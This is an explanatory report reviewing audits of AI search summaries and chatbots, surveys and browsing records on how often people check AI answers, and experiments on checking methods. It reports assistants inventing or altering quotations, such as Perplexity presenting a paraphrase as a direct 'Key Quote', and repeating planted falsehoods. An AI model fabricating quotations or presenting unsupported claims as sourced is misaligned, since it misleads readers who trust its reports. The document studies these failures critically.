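The most repeated number from the audit is an extrapolation. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the Miami Herald version of the article says that this means tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour. The calculation is:

5,000,000,000,000 searches ÷ 8,760 hours = about 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% = about 51 million wrong answers an hour

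The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if every search produces an AI Overview and every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question. The first condition is false, and the second very probably is too. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives an estimate of up to 225 billion false summaries a year from the same audit. That is half of 9% of five trillion, so the estimate appears to assume that half of all searches produce an overview.

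Changing both assumptions makes a big difference. The percentages in this table are illustrations, except for Oumi's 9%.

| Searches that show an AI Overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 million an hour | 17 million | 5.7 million |
| Half | 26 million | 8.6 million | 2.9 million |
| One in five | 10 million | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |

The estimate of "millions an hour" therefore holds even under fairly generous assumptions, while "tens of millions" requires an error rate at or near Oumi's. None of these figures measures how many people were misled. Some readers would have noticed the error, as Punwasi did, and others would have been looking for something else on the page.

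A better question, raised by The Decoder, is whether people end up with more correct information than they would have without the overview. Ordinary web pages contain errors too, so answering it requires testing the search results alongside the AI answers, which Oumi didn't do.

### Journalists grade the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used people instead of models as graders for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions based on real audience searches. The organisers left out Google's AI Overviews because they often didn't appear for current news questions.

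The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They checked its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant of its own. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least one problem, significant or minor.

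Sourcing was the most common of those problems. It was a significant problem in 31% of answers, including answers that gave no sources. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

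Some mistakes came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT still named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot did the same in an answer that also gave the date he died. The assistants also did badly on fast-changing stories. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

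The audit also found significant problems with direct quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Gemini's rate was 20% and Copilot's was 4%. When a BBC journalist asked Perplexity about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, it supplied two quotations that appeared to be invented and altered a third. A union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions" and presented as a direct quotation under the heading "Key Quotes".

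The study's design may have affected the results. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it gave the assistants an extra instruction they could fail to follow. The broadcasters were also grading how AI companies treat their work while campaigning for more control over how those companies use it. Hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove this conflict of interest, although the journalists knew the stories and could recognise distortions that an automated grader might miss.

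The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In its own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The later questions were less likely to concern developing stories, which may explain some of the drop. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference small enough to be chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other.

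The study is now old, since ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later international round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU still citing the 45% figure in July 2026.

An earlier test by Columbia University's Tow Center found even higher error rates on a narrower task. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave a passage from each article to eight AI search tools. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries across the eight tools. The Decoder reported that the tools got more than 60% wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%,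 and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

The test in CJR's original article, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, measured only citation. A tool that summarised an article perfectly but linked to the publisher's home page would not have been rated completely correct. The eight tools tested, which Search Engine Land lists, did not include AI Overviews, so the 60% figure is not an error rate for Google's summaries.

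### Newer audits

Chatbots did much better on news in a February 2026 study that Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Over 14 days, they asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, across six regional services and languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, or about 12%. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time.

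Multiple choice makes the task easier because a chatbot can eliminate options and will sometimes guess correctly. When the researchers asked the same questions without options, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17%. Search users rarely supply a list of possible answers, so the free-response result is probably more relevant to ordinary use.

Most of the errors in this study came from retrieval. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it used a different source with different facts. When chatbots found the right source, they nearly always answered correctly, which suggests that mistakes like the one about Yo-Yo Ma are a minority. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, because the chatbots often missed the Hindi article and used an English page instead. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article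 gave 7%, but a chatbot found 10 to 12% on an English industry site and answered 10%. That answer was graded as wrong, though the two publications may simply disagree.

The researchers then added a false detail to some of the American and Canadian questions. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% now scored between 19% and 70%, with GPT-5 the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it didn't always answer correctly even when it noticed the false detail.

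In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran an audit that addresses The Decoder's question about ordinary search. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and compared the answers with AI summaries and ordinary results from the largest search engines.

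The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries. Google's AI Overviews still debunked the stories in most cases, while Microsoft Bing's summaries mostly did not.

The comparison was lenient towards ordinary search. NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, though a reader could easily click on a bad link when a good one was also there. The chatbots' lead over ordinary search is therefore probably real, but the summaries' deficit might shrink under a stricter rule. The audit is also too small to support fine distinctions, with 30 questions and overviews for only 27 of them.

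Google again objected that the queries were rare, and added that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. But people who read only the first lines of an answer can miss context that comes later. NPR reported that, in one answer, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

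The July audit deliberately tested planted content, so its failure rate is not an estimate for ordinary questions. Its results fit a working paper by Morgan Wack, one of NPR's experts, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The false Swiggy helplines are an example of this.

### Health, legal rights and phone numbers

A wrong museum date counts the same as wrong medical advice in an error rate. Health answers have caused particular concern, and Oumi's list of related reports includes a Guardian article from January 2026 headlined "Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice". The risk of harm depends on how often an answer is wrong, how many people act on it and what happens to them. Oumi's 9% doesn't measure how often health answers are wrong, because its questions were mostly trivia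 like the Yo-Yo Ma question.

In the broadcasters' audit, the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu. Copilot responded that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A reader who followed the link would have found support for the claim, and would have caught the error only by noticing the article's date.

The public evidence on legal and financial rights also consists largely of examples. The consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot gave the false answer that passengers are entitled to a full refund whenever a flight is cancelled or delayed. Meta AI got both the time limits and the amounts of flight compensation wrong. ChatGPT's answer was that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, although it isn't for British residents, who don't need a visa. Copilot's error could be more harmful than ChatGPT's,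 because a traveller who believed it might cancel a trip and lose the fare, rather than buy an insurance policy they might want anyway.

Staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers, and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A benchmark with one reference answer per question would struggle to record that an answer can be right in England but wrong in Scotland. Asking every day also reveals inconsistent answers, which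 Oumi couldn't detect because it asked each question only once.

Phone numbers should be much easier to audit, because a company can confirm which numbers are its own, but the available estimate is poor. Seer Interactive's 36% figure comes from a marketing agency with an interest in how brands appear in AI answers. The report's title also refers to AI models in general, so the figure shouldn't be used as the error rate of AI Overviews. A single percentage also combines mistakes of very different severity. A disconnected number wastes a few minutes and another department's number is a nuisance, but a fraudster's number can cost thousands of dollars.

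A better audit would take a random sample of companies, including some with no helpline, and get the correct numbers from the companies themselves. The auditors would enter each query many times and call the wrong numbers to find out who answers. They would also record the ordinary search results for comparison and include indirect questions like the one about the misspelled name on a Southwest ticket.

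### Why the rates differ

Failure rates depend on what counts as a failure, and election questions are perhaps the most extreme example. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error.

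| Audit | Answers collected | Task | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center (CJR) | By March 2025 | Identify an article from a passage | Researchers | More than 60% wrong |
| EBU and BBC | May and June 2025 | Answer 30 news questions | Journalists | 45% with a significant problem, 20% significantly inaccurate |
| Oumi (Webb) | February 2026 | Answer hard factual questions | AI models | 9% wrong |
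| Stanford HAI | February 2026 | Choose the right answer about that day's news | Comparison with BBC stories | About 12% wrong |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | By May 2026 | Answer election questions | Forum AI | 90% with some failure, nearly 36% with a factual error |
| NPR | July 2026 | Respond to false state propaganda | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | About a quarter not debunked by chatbots |

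An average of these results would not describe any particular product or kind of question. Only Oumi's row covers AI Overviews. Differences within a single audit are more informative because most of the conditions stay the same. The broadcasters' results ranged from 9% to 48% depending on the question. Suzgun and Zou's results fell from above 88% correct to as low as 19% when a question contained a false detail.

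Auditors also disagree about how to score refusals to answer. In AA-Omniscience, "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) count refusals as failures. They report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, and that the gap came mainly from refusals. Counting refusals as failures makes sense in an audit of censorship, but not when a user asks for a fact such as a phone number.

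Human graders can judge whether an answer would mislead someone, but 271 journalists needed careful briefing to apply the same standard, and nobody can repeat that exercise every month. Automated grading makes errors, but it allowed Oumi to rerun its test after the model changed.

Audit results also go out of date, sometimes because of the audit itself. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said some of its responses had changed too. Anyone who repeated the same 30 questions would probably find an improvement, but would need new questions to learn whether the products had become more reliable.

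## Surveys and usage records: how often people check

Audits count wrong answers, but the harm those answers do depends partly on how many readers notice them. Technology companies and newsrooms both rely mostly on telling people to check what the AI produces. In surveys, people report whether they check, and browsing records show some of what they actually do. For search, the survey responses and the browsing records differ greatly.

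### What browsing records show

The best public record is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used data from 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app that logs the web addresses they visit. In March 2025, they made 68,879 different Google searches. The log didn't show what was on each page, so the researchers repeated every search in April and saved the results, including any AI summary and up to three of its links. Google produced a summary for 12,593 of the searches, or 18%.

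The researchers then used the next address in the log to work out what each person did after seeing the results.

| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site (the remainder) | About 65% | About 69% |

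People therefore opened a cited source about once in every hundred visits. If 1,000 AI Overviews had the 9% error rate that Oumi found on hard questions, 90 would be wrong. Readers would open a cited source for about one of those 90, unless they click more often when an answer is wrong. The source they open might not help, since Oumi found that the links often don't support the answer.

The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because the searches that showed a summary differed from those that didn't. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants its website and will click through to it, but a person asking for the date of a battle may never have intended to click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same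 click rates, adjusts statistically for the kind of query and each person's habits. It still makes no causal claim, because the researchers didn't control who saw a summary.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites an experiment in which Agarwal and Sen followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other websites. So the summaries probably do cause people to click less. But the 1% figure is more relevant than the gap to how often readers check a summary against its sources, and it doesn't depend on the comparison.

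### Google's objection

Google told Search Engine Journal that the Pew study had a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and that Google had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites (*Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*). Two weeks after the study came out, Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before.

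This is compatible with the study, because Reid also says that people are searching more. If searches doubled and the share that led to a click halved, total clicks would stay the same. Her post gives no click rate for pages with AI Overviews or for the links inside them. She accepts that people who want a quick answer, such as the date of the next full moon, may not click any further. The same may be true of people looking up a company's phone number.

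In Search Engine Journal, Duane Forrester, who used to work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, also objects that some 66,000 searches are a minute share of the almost 500 billion that Google handles each month. This objection is weak because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total. The number of people matters more than the number of searches, because one person's searches tend to resemble each other. The article also cites margins of error of 8 to 14 percentage points, but those are for individual age groups, which the main finding doesn't compare.

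A stronger objection is that the researchers reran the searches in April. AI summaries change often, and when the article's writer tried one query in two browsers, he got different summaries with entirely different links. If somebody in March clicked a cited link that had disappeared by April, the researchers would probably have recorded the click as a departure to another site. They also saved only the first three links in each summary, so they could have missed clicks on any others. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat above 1%, but even at three times the measured rate, people would open a cited source on only 3% of visits.

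Aaron Smith of Pew told the BBC that Pew's findings broadly agree with independent studies by web analytics firms, according to a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. But Whole Whale's *Google’s Gaslighting* reports that Semrush, a marketing software company, found that the share of searches without a click fell slightly for the same search terms after AI Overviews appeared, from 38.1% to 36.2%. Using the same terms avoids one problem with comparing different queries. The analysis counts a click on any result, though, so it doesn't show whether people opened the sources behind the AI answer.

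### Checks that leave no trace

An unopened link doesn't prove that the reader was misled, because the answer may have been right or the reader may have checked it some other way. Stephen Punwasi noticed Google's mistake about Hulk Hogan by reading the headline underneath, and a browsing log would have shown no click. Someone else might check the answer by searching again in different words, which the study counts as continuing to search.

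The study counted a session as over when the user left the browser for at least five seconds. The 26% would therefore include a traveller who left to compare a phone number with the one in the airline's app, as well as one who left to call a fraudster. The researchers also couldn't see checks made on paper or on devices without the tracking app.

People also click through to sources for reasons other than checking. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asked people why they click through to news sources. Of the chatbot users who do, 51% said they wanted more detail. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, but a log would record the same click for either reason.

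### What people say they do

People say they check AI answers much more often than browsing records suggest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States. Among those who had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in these answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

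The report describes these answers as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but the match seems weaker than that. If only the 33% ever clicked, and they searched as much as everyone else, they would need to click on only three summaries in a hundred to produce the 1% in the browsing study, a rate few people would call "often". The two groups weren't the same, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. People probably remember the times they looked something up better than the times they didn't, and they know which answer sounds responsible. The report warns about both problems.

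Half of the people who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them. Of those who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, we would expect those who distrusted the answers to click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to read more about a subject, or that they come to trust the answers after finding that the sources agree. Some respondents wrote that they check answers about health or politics elsewhere, but their comments don't show how often.

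The Reuters Institute's newest survey, reported in *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries, including the United States and five in Europe. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports from the same survey that 57% had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. This figure isn't comparable with the previous year's 50%, which covers people who happened to see an AI answer above their search results, not people who chose to ask an AI a question.

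In the same survey, 64% said that getting an answer faster and more easily was a main reason they use AI, while only 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources. The wish to save time may explain much of why people skip checking, since opening the sources can use up the time AI saved them.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% understates how often chatbot users click through, because it is a share of all respondents and only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share is about 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, though rounding makes that imprecise. In the institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author, says the low figure mostly reflects how few people use chatbots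 for news.

Other surveys, which ask different questions, produce lower numbers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The users surveyed include people who don't use ChatGPT for news, and keen news readers may well be more careful.

*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults said in August 2026 that they see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. In February, 60% said they read AI summaries and 30% said they didn't, according to *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The click rates in the browsing study date from March 2025, when people were less used to seeing these answers. Familiarity could have made readers more or less careful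 since then.

The polling company Morning Consult asked 2,208 US adults in May 2025 about a typical search. Ten percent said they only use the AI summary, and another 18% said they usually do but sometimes scroll down. Admitting this is mildly embarrassing, so the true shares could be higher.

The lowest figure for checking comes from a press release by Clear Spark Digital about its own survey of 2,127 US adults in April 2026. In it, 17.4% of AI users said they always verify what AI provides, while 78.5% of Americans said they had made a real-life decision based on information from an AI tool. The 17.4% excludes people who check selectively, which is probably sensible when someone checks every medical answer but not the cooking time for rice.

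### Journalists

Reporters have more reason to check AI answers than casual users do, and more training in how to check. The 2026 *State of Journalism* report from Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, put the share of journalists who use some form of AI in their work at 82%. That figure doesn't measure how often they check the output, and "some form of AI" could mean transcribing an interview or asking a chatbot for quotations, which carry very different risks.

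In the six-country survey from 2025, only 33% of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 25% in the UK and 44% in Argentina. These are respondents' guesses about what happens in newsrooms, and people who already trusted the news were much more likely to assume that checks take place.

Some employers have gone beyond written rules. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) summarises a March 2026 conference at which Chris Moran described the Guardian's approach. The newspaper had been building experimental AI tools, but Moran realised that the tools with real consequences were the general ones any journalist can open in a browser. The Guardian then introduced mandatory training, which covers how the models work, how often they rely on poor sources and why reporters should be sceptical of anything they produce.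 It has also updated its editorial code.

Moran seems right about which tools matter, since the false text in the published cases at Ars Technica and Politiken came from general tools. But staff who attend mandatory training may still not check what the tools produce.

At the same conference, Ryan McNeill of Reuters said that journalists who use AI to write code must be able to justify every coding decision. An editor could test this by picking a line and asking the journalist what it does. Editors could also ask for the sources of a few random quotations each week and record how many match. These records would be better evidence of checking than a survey, which relies on people to describe their own habits.

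### Accountants and analysts

There is little evidence on how often people check AI output in spreadsheets and finance. Dext polled UK accountants and bookkeepers about businesses harmed by wrong AI advice, but did not ask whether the respondents check AI-generated figures themselves. An accountant who reports a client's loss may still use these figures unchecked. Dext also sells accounting software, so it benefits if businesses distrust general chatbots.

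A survey on checking would need narrower questions than "Do you review AI output?" Almost everyone can answer yes to that, because glancing down a column can count as a review. Researchers would learn more by asking whether respondents recalculated the last AI-generated figure they used, and with what. Even then, companies that sell review software would have an interest in finding low rates of checking, and accountancy firms in finding high ones.

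Usage records would be less help in measuring how often people check AI answers in spreadsheets than they are for search. Someone who adds up a column on a pocket calculator leaves no trace in the workbook, and someone who writes a SUM formula to check a total may delete it afterwards.

The spreadsheet audits that Panko reviewed avoided this difficulty because the auditors looked for errors in finished workbooks rather than asking the makers how careful they had been. An organisation could do the same with AI-generated figures if it marked them when they were entered. An auditor would later recalculate a random sample and count the wrong values still present when someone used the workbook. This would measure how many errors got past everyone, though it would not show who had checked what.

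## Tests of checking methods: what catches which error

Researchers have run many experiments on how people judge AI answers, and have measured how accurately software checks claims or detects AI text. They seem to have done much less research on the simple checks that would have caught most of the errors in the case reports, such as adding up a column again or searching a document for a quotation. We can still work out which errors these checks would miss.

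### Recalculating a figure

A reviewer can check a total in a few seconds by writing a native formula over the same cells and subtracting the AI's figure. If that figure is in B14, =SUM(B2:B13)-B14 should give zero. Excel's arithmetic is reliable, so the main risk is choosing the wrong cells. Copying the range from the AI's formula will repeat any mistake in it, so it is safer to select the cells afresh. If the AI wrote a formula, the reviewer can also change one of the inputs. If the total should change but doesn't, the formula probably contains a typed constant.

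A control total is a figure from outside the AI's output that the output has to match. Suppose a charity asks an AI tool to sort 240 donations worth £18,650 into four funds. The finished table should have 240 rows, and the four fund totals should add up to the £18,650 on the bank statement. If a donation is missing, both tests fail, and if an amount has changed, only the second fails. Both tests pass if a donation is in the wrong fund, so someone still has to read some of the entries.

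Recalculation also can't catch wrong inputs. A native formula would have correctly added up the false contract values at the Department of Veterans Affairs. To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare some of the values with the original documents, which takes minutes rather than seconds.

### Finding a phone number independently

Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* advises people to ignore contact details in AI Overviews and take the number from the company's official website. A number printed on a bank card or shown in the company's app is just as good, because a fraudster who posts on forums controls neither. Typing the website's address or using a bookmark is safer than searching for the site, which can turn up an imitation. These checks usually take a minute or two, but they take much longer when the official number is out of date or the company has no helpline,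 as was the case when several victims went searching.

Tom's Guide also suggests copying the phone number into a second search, which it says takes thirty seconds. Complaints about the number are a good reason not to call, but finding none means little because the number may be new. The second search may also return the same planted posts that misled the AI, which would seem to confirm the number.

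### Searching for the exact words

Readers can check a quotation by searching the original source for four or five consecutive words from the middle of the quote. A longer search can fail because of a curly apostrophe or a hyphen at the end of a line, so it helps to try a second phrase before deciding that the quote is false. For a speech, readers can search the captions to find the passage and then listen to it.

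Searching the source for a quote's exact words catches invented quotes and paraphrases in quotation marks. A checker still has to read the sentences around the match, because a search doesn't show who is speaking or whether the words mean what the article implies. The search can't confirm a quote from an unrecorded interview, and it won't find an exact match for a translated quote.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how long it takes to check a quote against its source. In its experiment, people took about 46 seconds to check each fact against a full article. At that rate, a reporter who uses 40 quotes a week would spend about half an hour checking them. Long reports may take more time, although searching the text is quicker than reading it.

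*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule in September 2026 that would require a human to verify the quotations, citations and legal authorities in any filing prepared with generative AI.

### Contacting the people involved

If a quote has no written or recorded source, an editor can contact the person quoted, using an address that the writer didn't supply. Asking "Did you speak to this writer, and when?" works better than asking "Is this quote right?", because people usually know whether an interview took place, even when an invented quote sounds like something they said. Some will have forgotten the interview, though, and others may deny a remark they regret. Writing the email takes a few minutes, but the reply can take days, so this check suits features better than breaking news.

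Identity checks work best before an editor commissions anything. The editor can ask for full payment details, hold a short video call about how the writer will do the reporting, and contact a previous editor at the publication's own address. A real person who makes up quotes can pass all three checks, so they don't replace contacting the sources. Nobody seems to have measured how many fake writers these checks stop, and the known cases include only writers who slipped up at some point.

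### How well people spot wrong answers

A wrong AI answer can leave people worse off than no AI answer. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and a working search page. One group saw only ordinary results, and 65.9% of them answered correctly. Another group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. Only 43.2% of them answered correctly, but they were about as confident as the first group.

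Across the whole trial, people who opened at least one search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This doesn't prove that opening results helped, because careful people may open more of them. A third group also saw the wrong overview, along with a chatbot that coached them on judging sources but refused to answer the question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly and only 42% opened any result. The conversations lasted about three minutes on average, and some participants found the chatbot tedious. The coaching may have used up time they would have spent checking.

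The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows that how well people catch wrong answers depends heavily on what they check them against. They gave 162 people 15 answers each, which an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages selected by search software, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

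| What people checked against | Seconds per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | About 40% | About 2% |

The share of correct judgements hardly differs between the groups, but people who read the AI explanation missed more than twice as many errors as those who had the full article. They accepted nearly everything, and most of it was correct. A company that measured only overall accuracy could easily conclude that the explanations saved time and did little harm.

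The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people for each. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer, and many more when they saw only arguments in favour.

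Links to sources help people catch wrong AI answers, but only somewhat. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI's answers. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, 21.8% of people's final answers were right. Adding links raised this to 31.8%, but adding both links and an explanation raised it to only 23.1%.

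Most participants never clicked a link. When people clicked and the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't click, and spent about twice as long on the question. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so 37% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary searches. On the other hand, the links were real and mostly relevant, which is not always true of links in AI Overviews.

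People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given suggestions without errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

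*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which AI assistants to trust. Participants discussed several questions on science, logic and probability with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one persuaded them no more often.

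This matters for search summaries because readers seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

### Warnings and highlighting

General warnings are the cheapest safeguard for a company to add, but they don't seem to do much. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) showed 186 medical students a ChatGPT diagnosis that disagreed with their own. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without it. But they ignored most of the advice even without the warning, so there was little for it to prevent, and the result is weaker evidence about people who follow AI most of the time.

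A slightly different disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. It helped participants tell good advice from bad on law school admission questions, but had no clear benefit when they estimated quantities such as the number of chickpeas. It didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate on either task. A warning may also lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

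Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of this kind in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, although the evidence is limited. The review also distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can make people more sceptical without getting them to check anything. For a spreadsheet tool, "this function may leave out rows in long lists" would probably help more than "AI-generated content may be incorrect", because users would know to count the rows.

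Highlighting doubtful text can help if it marks the right text. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested colouring words to which the model had given a low probability. When the advice was bad, people then kept their own answer 62% of the time instead of 44%. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. A low probability can mean that several words would have fit, which doesn't indicate whether the fact is right.

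In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare each sentence of its own answers with the source documents, and the page highlighted the sentences that failed. Twelve people used these answers to complete quizzes about fictional companies. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlighting, 84.4% with one colour, and 87.5% with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims. Adding explanations did not raise scores further, although people ranked that version as the most useful.

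The model behind the highlights labelled 96.5% of the sentences correctly, far better than checkers usually do on mixed real material. When the researchers reversed the labels in a follow-up, quiz scores were lower, so poor highlighting could do harm by steering readers away from the errors.

### Automated claim checkers

A claim checker is software that tests whether a source document supports a sentence. Hobbs and Hinson built one that combines several models and tried it on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from about 60% on one set of claims to 91% on another.

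Two of the models in the system, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a company runs such a checker on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It would catch about 67 of the unsupported claims and miss the other 33. It would also wrongly flag about 99 of the 900 supported claims, so about 40% of its 166 flags would be correct.

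*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested versions of an automated verifier. The best version caught 47 of the 59 rows of test data that contained a hallucination, but only about half of the claims it flagged were hallucinations.

*DEER* (2025) reports on a checker that costs 95 cents per 1,000 claims and was 77.0% accurate on one test set and 88.5% on another. Paying a person to read the flags costs more. At 46 seconds each, 166 flags would take about two hours, while checking all 1,000 claims by hand would take almost 13. But if people catch 74% of the errors they look at, as in the experiment with full articles, reading only the flagged claims would find about 50 of the 100 unsupported claims, compared with 74 for checking every claim. These figures are rough because they combine results from different experiments.

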